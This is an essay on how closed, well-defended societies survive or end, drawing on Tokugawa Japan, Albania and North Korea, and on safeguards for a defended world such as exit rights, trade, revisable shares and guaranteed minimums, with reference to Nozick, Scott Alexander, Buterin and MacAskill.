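Economists can rarely observe a country that does not trade, but Japan went from almost no foreign trade to nearly free trade within seven years. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, Bernhofen and Brown (2005) asked how much richer Japan would have had to be in 1851–1853, just before it opened, to afford what it could have consumed with trade.

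They took Japan's imports and exports after it opened and valued them at the prices people had paid before. Suppose a country imports cloth that used to cost 30 at home and pays for it with silk that used to cost 20. The country gains at most 10, because the extra silk may have become more expensive to make as production grew. For Japan, the same calculation gave about 0.22 ryo (a gold coin) per person, when average income was probably between 2.5 and 3.8 ryo. The gain was therefore at most 8 or 9 percent of national income.

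Bernhofen and Brown (2012) later estimated that Japan would have lost 6.3 to 7.7 percent of its economy's productive capacity if it had stopped trading again in the first years after it opened.

Not everyone gained. Cheap foreign cloth forced as much as a fifth of the labor force to move from making cotton textiles to other work. Bernhofen and Brown also cite the historian Osamu Saito's finding that the real wages of urban day laborers may have fallen by half.

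Both estimates leave out most of what Japan eventually learned from foreigners. Bernhofen and Brown chose years before Western machinery began to arrive in quantity because they wanted to isolate the effect of trade. They criticized an earlier estimate of 65 percent partly because it included years in which foreign technology had started to matter. That objection is fair when measuring the gains from trade, but a ruler who closes the border gives up the technology too.

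The growth rates they cite suggest this is the larger loss. Income per person grew by roughly 0.15 to 0.4 percent a year under isolation and by about 1.5 percent in the later nineteenth century, when Japan was importing machines and methods. Over a century, growth of 1.5 percent a year makes people more than four times as rich, compared with about one and a half times at 0.4 percent. At the faster rate, Japan would have matched the one-time gain from trade in less than six years.

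### How closed societies last and end

Japan was never completely closed under the Tokugawa family of military rulers. In the 1630s the government forbade Japanese people to go abroad, on pain of death, and expelled the Portuguese. Dutch and Chinese merchants could still trade at Nagasaki under tight control. Bernhofen and Brown estimate that these merchants brought in about 230 pieces of woolen cloth a year around 1830. The Dutch could charge two and a half to almost five times the price of similar cloth in Canton. In the first half-year of open trade in 1859, more than 15,000 pieces of woolens arrived.

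Some knowledge came in too. In 1720 the ruler relaxed a ban on foreign books, and in 1774 a group of Japanese doctors published a translation of a European anatomy text. These imports improved medicine and astronomy without threatening the government. Isolation lasted more than two hundred years, most of them peaceful, and ended only after American warships arrived. In a summary of their research, Bernhofen and Brown describe what happened in 1859 as the "forced imposition of an open trading regime." If Japan's coastal defenses had been strong enough, its rulers could have ignored the ships and kept the country isolated longer, though their finances were already in trouble.

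Albania shows that a closed society can also end without foreign force. Enver Hoxha ruled the country from 1944 until he died in 1985. He broke in turn with Yugoslavia, the Soviet Union and China, each of which had been giving him aid. The 1976 constitution banned foreign credit and investment, and guards shot people who tried to cross the border.

The regime survived Hoxha by about six years. By then Albania was the poorest country in Europe, and many people secretly watched Italian television and could see how Italians lived. After the other communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, thousands of Albanians climbed into foreign embassies, students demonstrated in the capital, and Hoxha's successor allowed other parties to compete. The ruling party lost power in the 1992 election. The closed border had kept people from leaving for decades, and about a fifth of the population emigrated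 between 1989 and 2001, close to the 2 percent a year in the invented example.

North Korea has lasted longer. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, through a 1990s famine that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. The government issues radios that receive only its own stations, and a 2020 law allows it to execute people who distribute South Korean films. When the government sealed the Chinese border during the Covid pandemic, the number of North Koreans reaching the South fell from 1,047 in 2019 to 63 in 2021.

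But North Korea depends on China, which accounts for most of its trade, supplies much of its fuel, and has often sent refugees back. The Albanian regime had lost its last patron more than ten years before it fell. Closed societies may therefore depend on at least one neighbor that wants them to survive, and strong borders would not stop that neighbor from helping.

Closed societies also need not be peaceful. North Korea has sold missiles abroad for decades, and in 2024 it sent soldiers to fight for Russia against Ukraine.

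Three well-known cases are too few to establish how long closed societies usually last, but each ended or survived for a different reason, and defense dominance would affect each one differently. It would have helped the Tokugawa rulers keep out the warships that ended their isolation, but it would have done little for Albania's rulers, since no foreign army threatened them when they fell. It would let the Kims spend less on weapons and use the savings to buy off their generals or feed people.

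### Would falling behind break the walls?

If closed societies grow more slowly, their defenses might eventually become obsolete, as Japan's did. The contest model can be used to estimate roughly how long that could take. We start with a defensive advantage of 99 to 1, where full deterrence costs about 1 percent of the land's value. We then assume that a rival's weapons improve by 1.5 percent a year and the closed society's defenses by 0.4 percent, in line with the two growth rates for Japan.

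After one century the advantage falls to about 33 and the cost rises to 3 percent. The cost reaches 9 percent after two centuries and 27 percent after three. After about 360 years the advantage drops below 2, and full deterrence is no longer worth buying. A closed society could therefore be safe for centuries but still be bound to fall eventually.

This calculation assumes smooth progress, but military technology often improves in jumps. Steamships and explosive shells changed naval warfare within a few decades, and Japan's rulers had little time to respond after seeing what these technologies could do.

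But a society that is backward in most respects can still keep up in one. North Korea is far poorer than South Korea, but it bought equipment for enriching uranium from the network of a Pakistani engineer, A. Q. Khan, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. If a few purchased or stolen weapons are enough to deter everyone, slow growth in the rest of the economy hardly matters. Closed societies may also keep up in police technology, as China's facial recognition suggests.

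At technological maturity, closed societies would stop falling behind, and even slow ones could catch up. They are therefore in most danger while technology is still changing quickly. If their defenses fail during that period, the neighbor that forces them open may be the most decent one or just the best armed.

Slower growth also reduces a society's share of the world's wealth, even when its land is secure. If an open society grows by 2 percent a year and a closed one with the same starting output grows by 1 percent, the open one has about 73 percent of their combined output after a century. The open society then has more to offer migrants and more influence over anyone who wants to trade, but it doesn't gain any of the closed society's land.

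### Fear that nothing corrects

Some societies close themselves off because they are afraid. Jervis's 1978 article gives a reason to expect that cheap defense would calm them. Governments often arm because they feel threatened, but their neighbors can't tell whether they are frightened or ambitious, and arm in response. If defense is cheap and looks different from offense, a frightened state can protect itself without alarming its neighbors, while a state that buys offensive weapons reveals its ambitions. Jervis thought that if both conditions held, states content with what they have could live together fairly easily.

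His reasoning explains why a sensible government would relax, but not what would happen to governments that stay afraid anyway. Suppose two societies could each produce 100, and spending 1 on defense is enough. The calm one spends 1 and keeps 99. The fearful one closes its border, which lowers its output to 91, and spends 20 on fortifications, so it keeps 71. It is much poorer but just as safe, and it can go on like this indefinitely.

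Misjudging a threat was more dangerous when conquest was possible. A government that was too trusting could lose its country, and one that was too suspicious could start an unnecessary war or drive its neighbors into an alliance. Defense dominance protects both kinds of government from their mistakes, so it removes the selection against excessive fear as well as the selection against excessive trust.

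Hoxha expected Albania to be invaded from several directions and covered the country with well over a hundred thousand concrete bunkers, at great cost to one of the poorest populations in Europe. The invasion never came, which he could take as evidence that the bunkers were working.

Isolation also removes the experience that might correct the fear. Suppose people think there is a 50 percent chance that their neighbors are hostile, and a meeting is twice as likely to be friendly if the neighbors aren't hostile. After five friendly meetings, their estimate falls to about 3 percent, but if they never meet their neighbors, it stays at 50 percent.

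Models of cooperation between groups support the same conclusion. Many evolutionary models predict that hostility to outsiders is inevitable, yet conflict between groups has declined over the past few centuries. *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited* (De, Gelfand and colleagues, 2015) addresses this discrepancy with models in which hostility fell dramatically when people moved around more. In highly mobile societies, people were more likely to base their behavior on the individual they were dealing with than on that person's group. If this is right, a society that stops movement also preserves the conditions in which hostility does well.

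A ruler may have his own reasons to keep that hostility alive, even if he doesn't believe that foreigners want to kill his subjects. If his subjects believe it, they are more likely to accept guards at the border, and the guards make it harder for them to find out that it is false.

Fear of contact is sometimes reasonable, though. According to the IMF's account, the population of the Aztec empire fell from about 20 million to just over a million within a century of the Spanish landing in 1519. Violence killed many people, but disease killed most, and it could have done so even if the Spanish had come only to trade. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Andamans, drive visitors away with arrows. Indian law forbids anyone to approach, partly because outsiders could bring diseases the islanders have no resistance to.

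A closed border can therefore protect a vulnerable people or trap people who want to leave. Whether the guards are keeping people out or in helps to distinguish the two cases. The Sentinelese aim their arrows at people who try to land, whereas East German guards mostly shot at people trying to leave.

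## What else a defended world needs

A closed border is hard to open from outside because the advantage of defense also protects the border guards. If a government puts 1 unit of resources into its defenses and has an advantage of 99 to 1, an outside force needs 99 units for an even chance of breaking in. Outsiders face the same disadvantage if they try to force the government to keep a promise to its subjects, so the safeguards of a defended world have to work without an invasion.

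People can put a safeguard in place early, while holders are still vulnerable and would lose something by refusing. People can also build the safeguard into the defensive technology or the grant of territory, so that a holder can't accept either without it. Or they can choose safeguards that serve the holder's interest and need little enforcement.

In the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, the US Congress attached conditions to the land northwest of the Ohio River before any state existed there to object. It banned slavery and guaranteed jury trials. The ban largely held, though some slaveholders already in the region kept their slaves for decades. Congress also promised good faith toward the Native Americans who lived there, but the government broke that promise because few people with the power to enforce it wanted to.

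### Nozick's framework and Alexander's islands

The philosopher Robert Nozick described a world of independent communities in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He did not believe that one kind of society could be best for people as different as the Buddha and Frank Sinatra. His utopia is a framework in which anyone may found a community on almost any principles and nobody may force others to join. A community can restrict books or share all property, as long as its members joined voluntarily. People leave communities they dislike and copy those that flourish. Nozick calls this process a filter. It lets people find good societies without designing one in advance, and retry failed ideas if conditions change.

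The framework rests on a thought experiment in which people imagine worlds into existence and move between them. *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out that this assumes people can leave a world and create a new one without effort or loss. But in a defended world, a ruler may control the only way out, and every piece of land may already have an owner.

The blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar world with a central government in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagines a wizard who reveals an unknown chain of islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians settle one island and lesbian separatists another. The central government, UniGov, commands a shared military that stops any colony from invading another. UniGov also limits pollution that crosses borders and guarantees that people can leave their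 colony.

Nozick likewise thought the main task of a central authority would be to prevent communities from seizing one another. Defense dominance would prevent most such seizures. But his authority and UniGov also have to protect people from their own communities, and defense dominance makes this harder, because a colony's defenses keep out UniGov's rescuers as well as its neighbors' soldiers.

Neither writer says what the communities should finally become. MacAskill also leaves the end state open when he discusses society after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans. In a January 2026 essay for Forethought, he proposes aiming for "viatopia," an intermediate state from which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society would keep many options open, let better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody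 could easily overturn these arrangements. Defense dominance could provide much of that stability, but it does little to keep options open for people living under a well-defended tyrant.

### Defenses that people and towns hold

Buterin wants defensive tools in many hands so that safety doesn't depend on good people being in charge. In *d/acc* he explains what could go wrong if any one part of his program were missing. If many people hold power but attack is easy, someone may pose as everyone's protector and keep power permanently. If defense is strong but centralized, the central authority can itself be the danger. He cites the World Health Organization, which for years did not acknowledge that Covid spread through the air. If people defend themselves but stop advancing, whoever cheats and advances anyway gets ahead.

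He also wants to combine these tools with technology that helps people thrive, because safety alone doesn't make the world great. He finds that the same inventions often provide both safety and a better life. Solar panels and batteries, for example, supply clean energy and make a town less dependent on a distant grid. This overlap gives a ruler a selfish reason to allow them, because his factories get cheap electricity, even though he can't easily cut off the towns' supply. But the ruler may prefer a version he controls, such as a single large solar plant, just as he may prefer phones whose keys his police can copy.

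Giving many small groups the means to defend themselves also protects local tyrants. Suppose each ruler has a one-in-ten chance of being abusive. In a population of a million, an average of 100,000 people would be trapped under abusive rulers, whether the million live in one state or in a thousand equal towns. The towns are better mainly because victims have about 900 decent towns nearby, which helps only if they can leave their own. The Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden might have denied women the vote for longer if it could have safely ignored the federal court.

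Being safe from a ruler is also different from having power over him. Crossbows and guns let commoners with little training kill knights, so rulers had reason to bargain with them. If everyone is safe behind walls, including the ruler, his subjects can refuse to pay or work for him but can't remove him, and refusing gives them leverage only while he needs their money or labor.

### A way out

In one of Alexander's examples, the founders of a Christian colony have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free flight to a colony that suits her, and UniGov destroys any city that tries to stop her. Because children may not know they can leave, a UniGov representative teaches every child a class about the other colonies. The capital accepts anyone, so everyone has somewhere to go.

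Alexander expects free exit to discipline oppressors as well as rescue victims, because factory owners who lose workers have to offer better terms. Free exit therefore partly serves rulers who want to attract people, but a ruler whose machines do the work has no such reason to allow it.

Alexander himself doubts that many people would use the right to leave. Americans can move to another state by renting a room there, and many prefer Canada's policies to their own, yet few move for political reasons. Friends, jobs and property keep them where they are. This is a good reason to doubt that exit will fix moderately bad governments, but a weaker reason to doubt its value under tyranny, because East Germans left in large numbers while they could.

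Nozick saw that telling people to leave a community is harsher than telling them not to join, because members have already built lives there. His remedy is for people to sign a contract when they join that entitles them to compensation if the community later changes its character, which they can use to move. But if the community is well defended, members may have no way to make it pay.

He also left open what people owe a community when they leave it. The community may have paid for someone's education in return for a promise to work there, or the person may be abandoning a family or escaping punishment for a crime. A ruler can use such obligations as a pretext for stopping people from leaving. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging educated emigrants, most of them Jews, several years' pay for their schooling. It stopped collecting the fee the next year, after members of the US Congress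 threatened to withhold trade benefits.

Exit also does little for those who stay. The economist Albert Hirschman called the alternative "voice," a say in how one's own society runs. Carson, in *Exit and Voice*, criticizes mainstream libertarians for putting exit ahead of voice and argues for a mixture of the two. *Exit, Voice, and Empire* (2014) adds that when one group is hugely successful, a dissenter usually gains more by changing it slightly than by starting over.

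Starting a new community is hard even when the host government is friendly. In 2023 people from the Ethereum, longevity and AI communities, among others, lived together in Montenegro for two months in an experiment called Zuzalu. Buterin writes in *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025) that the experiment succeeded but left open what should happen next. Its participants needed a government willing to let them in. If every government could safely refuse entry, people who wanted to found a community would need land that someone had reserved for them before borders became so secure.

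### Trade and information

Outsiders can sometimes pay for changes they can't impose by force. If a ruler gains 2 from a cruel practice and a neighbor would pay up to 10 to end it, any price between 2 and 10 leaves both better off. Between 1963 and 1989, West Germany paid East Germany, mostly in goods, to release more than 33,000 political prisoners, whom no army could have freed without risking a world war.

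Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill examine such bargains between people with different moral views in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). In one example, most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, and a minority wants as much total well-being as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, each gets nearly everything it wants. Two groups can also share the same resources. If one group values bliss and the other values wisdom, they could create a society whose members have both.

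These gains shrink when both sides want the same thing for incompatible purposes. For example, two groups that each want every temple dedicated to their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Trade also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless a neighbor who does care hands over resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even if people carry out only a few such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good in the future. A ruler who is paid to end a cruel practice also has a reason to invent another, and West Germany's payments may have given East Germany a reason to arrest more people. Neighbors could refuse to pay to end any abuse that began after an agreed date, but its victims would then keep suffering.

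Information can enter a closed country more easily than goods or soldiers. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) proposes hard-to-censor communication and planning tools that would let people under autocracy organize even against advanced AI surveillance. A ruler gains nothing from such tools, so they would have to be built into devices he wants for other reasons, or reach his subjects before he can control every device.

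Alexander's UniGov, by contrast, lets each colony decide how much contact it has with the others, and nobody may broadcast to it or bring in televisions against its will. The main exception is the children's class. Alexander wants to protect people who chose a quiet or devout life. Nozick raises the same difficulty when he imagines parents who don't want their children to know about a sexually free community a hundred miles away. But a tyrant can describe his censorship in the same terms. A rule could separate the cases by letting a community refuse broadcasts but not stop adult members from looking things up.

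### Shares that can still change

If one person or party owns everything, nobody outside is left to trade with or to take people in. Suppose 1 in 100 people has a moral view that would greatly improve the future. If 5 people chosen at random divide the stars, the chance that at least one of them has this view is about 5 percent. If 500 people divide them, the chance is more than 99 percent, and a person with that view could then bargain with the rest.

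MacAskill thinks finders keepers will probably be the default rule in space. He points out that the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever captured it first could outgrow everyone else without attacking them. He suggests delaying claims in space, perhaps through rules that take effect once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of the Earth's. A treaty could also require international agreement for any claim outside the solar system. He thinks an advocate might get such a clause adopted now with little resistance. Officials don't expect rapid space settlement for decades, and people accept a limit more easily before they know whom it will bind.

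MacAskill also wants major new laws to expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law and constitution naturally expires after 19 years, because the Earth belongs to the living. MacAskill's more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years, which took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

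Expiry is hard to enforce in a defended world, because a holder whose 19-year grant has run out can stay, and evicting him is as hard as conquering him. Early rules can prevent someone from claiming a star much more reliably than later rules can make him give it back.

An essay in the online journal Cato Unbound argues that another of Jefferson's ideas, a rebellion every twenty years or so, would badly disrupt society and the economy. It adds that the framers of the US Constitution hoped to avoid such upheaval through individual rights and checks and balances. Renewing a law is much less disruptive, but a holder who expects to lose the vote may still arm himself before the deadline.

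MacAskill also gives an argument against dividing power. If the future goes well only when people get two questions right, and each has a 50 percent chance of being answered correctly, then two people who each decide one question independently will both be right 25 percent of the time. One person who tends to get either both right or both wrong could succeed up to 50 percent of the time. MacAskill still warns against using this argument to justify seeking power, partly because people who want power are poor judges of their own virtue. The argument also applies more to dividing decisions than to dividing land, because a hundred holders who each make every decision in their own territory give the world a hundred chances to get both questions right somewhere.

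### A minimum for every inhabitant

Children, prisoners and the very ill may be unable to leave or bargain, so they need protection where they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick later argued that any society may make one layer of ethics mandatory, the "ethics of respect," which consists of rights against interference. MacAskill similarly asks whether the owner of a star system should be free to create beings that suffer terribly.

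Nozick's 1974 framework was weaker in one respect, because he thought a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. He argued that people may choose some things for themselves that nobody else may choose for them. But a slave has given up the right to leave, which was supposed to keep communities decent. A guaranteed minimum would therefore have to include some rights that people cannot sign away.

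People will disagree about what belongs in the minimum. Alexander distinguishes a strict principle of harm, which covers violence and theft, from a loose one that also covers indirect damage to society. Under the loose version, one group can call gay marriage harmful and another can call religious schools harmful, and each will try to use the government against the other. A short list is easier to agree on early, but it would leave out much cruelty that involves neither violence nor theft.

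This safeguard is also the hardest to reconcile with a ruler's self-interest. He might protect skilled workers because he needs them, but not prisoners or unwanted children. The most promising approach is to make an inspector's office inside the territory a condition of the grant. An inspector already there doesn't have to break through the walls, though the ruler could still expel or bribe the inspector.

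### The enforcer's own walls

UniGov needs much more than an embassy if the colony refuses to let the daughter go. Against a defensive advantage of 99 to 1, it would have to spend 891 for every 1 the colony spends to have a 90 percent chance of getting in. If a thousand colonies each contribute 1 to its budget, UniGov would need most of that money just to be able to force its way into one colony at a time. A force that large could also conquer the colonies one after another, starting with those that object. A force too small to do that would probably be unable to free the daughter.

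Defense dominance would then protect UniGov's capital as well. If UniGov has a 0.5 percent chance each year of being captured by people who want to rule, the chance of capture is about 39 percent over a century and more than 99 percent over a thousand years. Because the danger grows the longer an enforcer has to last, this favors doing most of the enforcement while people are dividing the territory, then dismantling the force before anyone can turn it against them.

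Nozick wrote that he was ignoring how to control a central authority because he had nothing special to add to existing work on federations and checks and balances. Alexander avoids the problem by giving the job to a kindly wizard. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* takes UniGov as a model because its task is limited, and treats the right of exit as its core protection. But even in Alexander's story, UniGov's task grows from banning war to regulating pollution, broadcasts and child-rearing, and taxing people who leave a colony after using its schools.

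Nozick thought his framework was equivalent to a minimal state, which does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports that the political philosopher Chandran Kukathas denies the equivalence. An authority that teaches every child and pays for flights does more than a minimal state would.

Buterin has proposed a way to limit an enforcer's discretion. He suggests that industrial AI hardware should run only if three major international bodies approve it every week, which would make an emergency pause in AI development possible. At least one of the bodies would be independent of any military. The approval would cover every device or none, so the bodies couldn't switch off a rival's machines and keep their own running.

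Defensive machines could carry a similar lock that lets them work only while their territory allows people to leave. But a lock that can only switch off everyone's defenses at once is useless against a single tyranny. If it can switch off one territory's defenses at a time, whoever controls it can again choose victims, and an attacker who stole the codes could defeat any defender. The tyrant would also have years to find and remove the lock.

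### Constraint without stagnation

When Carlsmith argued for restricting competition, a member of his audience suggested banning only locust-like values. He replied that this would make the problem easier if the other ways good values can fall behind turned out to be harmless, but people would have to check each one. Another audience member pointed out that nobody starts out as a full locust. Agents would come to value growth for its own sake gradually, so a narrow ban still needs someone to decide how much is too much.

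He also warns that people who ask for more control imagine an ideal version of it and may get something worse. The dangers he lists include tyranny, incompetence, sameness and the habits of guilds, which protect their members by shutting out newcomers. A ban on locusts could shut out newcomers in the same way if existing owners decided which ones were too ambitious.

Nozick accepted that some communities would stagnate. He thought people should be free to stay as they are, without being taxed for failing to innovate. This does little harm to the rest of the world if members can leave and other communities keep experimenting. A single authority that slowed everyone down would do much more harm, because nobody would see what they were missing.

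Weaker competition can even help new ideas. *Studies On Slack* (2020), also by Alexander, uses the evolution of the eye as an example. An animal with only the first part of an eye is worse off, because that part uses resources but doesn't let it see. Under perfect competition the animal always dies, but under weaker competition its descendants may last long enough to evolve the next part. A society might likewise need decades of safety before the benefits of a new kind of school or court appear. But people also need to compare results and drop what fails, which is easier when information is open and they are free to leave.

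When defense is easier than attack, a society can restrain itself more safely, but it is also harder to impose restraint on anyone who refuses it. The case for stopping locusts is therefore strongest before they own anything, when enforcing a narrow rule takes much less force.

### Four holders compared

The table applies the five safeguards to a Swiss canton before 1798, a medieval castle, Japan under the Tokugawa, and a future settler who reaches a star system first and keeps it.

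| | Swiss canton | Feudal castle | Tokugawa Japan | First settler of a star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense held by people and towns** | Yes for male citizens, no for subjects | No, the lord held it | No, the lords and their warriors held it | Only if residents control the machines |
| **Exit** | Usually, but often taxed | Illegal for many, though some escaped to towns | No, on pain of death | Only with a ship and a destination |
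| **Open trade and information** | Mostly | Some | Very little | Messages, but few goods |
| **Broad and revisable shares** | Many cantons, but fixed subject lands | Many lords, but hereditary | About 260 lords, whom the ruler could move | No |
| **Minimum for every inhabitant** | Weak for subjects | Weak | Weak | Only if the grant requires it |

The canton most lacked a guaranteed minimum for every inhabitant, citizen or not. Its citizens had arms, markets and a vote, and they used them to keep their subjects under their rule. More trade or stronger town walls would have done little for a villager in Thurgau whose bailiff had bought the right to judge him.

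The most important safeguard that villagers around the castle lacked was a defense of their own. Where villagers could defend themselves, as in Dithmarschen, lords could not easily exploit them. Being able to leave also mattered, but it depended on someone else's defenses. In parts of Europe, a serf who lived in a town for a year and a day became free, and the town's walls helped keep the lord from dragging him back.

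Tokugawa Japan needed to let people leave and return, because those who did would also have brought back foreign knowledge. Nakahama Manjirō, a shipwrecked fisherman whom American whalers rescued, risked execution when he came home in 1851 after ten years away. The government questioned him for months, but within a few years it employed him as a translator and teacher of navigation. Thousands of such travelers over two centuries would have made isolation much harder to maintain.

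The most important constraint on the settler is a limit on the initial share of stars. Before launch, other people can withhold the industry and permission that the settler depends on, so they can demand a port, an inspector and machines that the residents control. They can also reserve some stars for others. If the settler owns every star within reach, a resident who wants to leave has nowhere to go, and no neighbor can offer anything in exchange for better treatment of those who stay.
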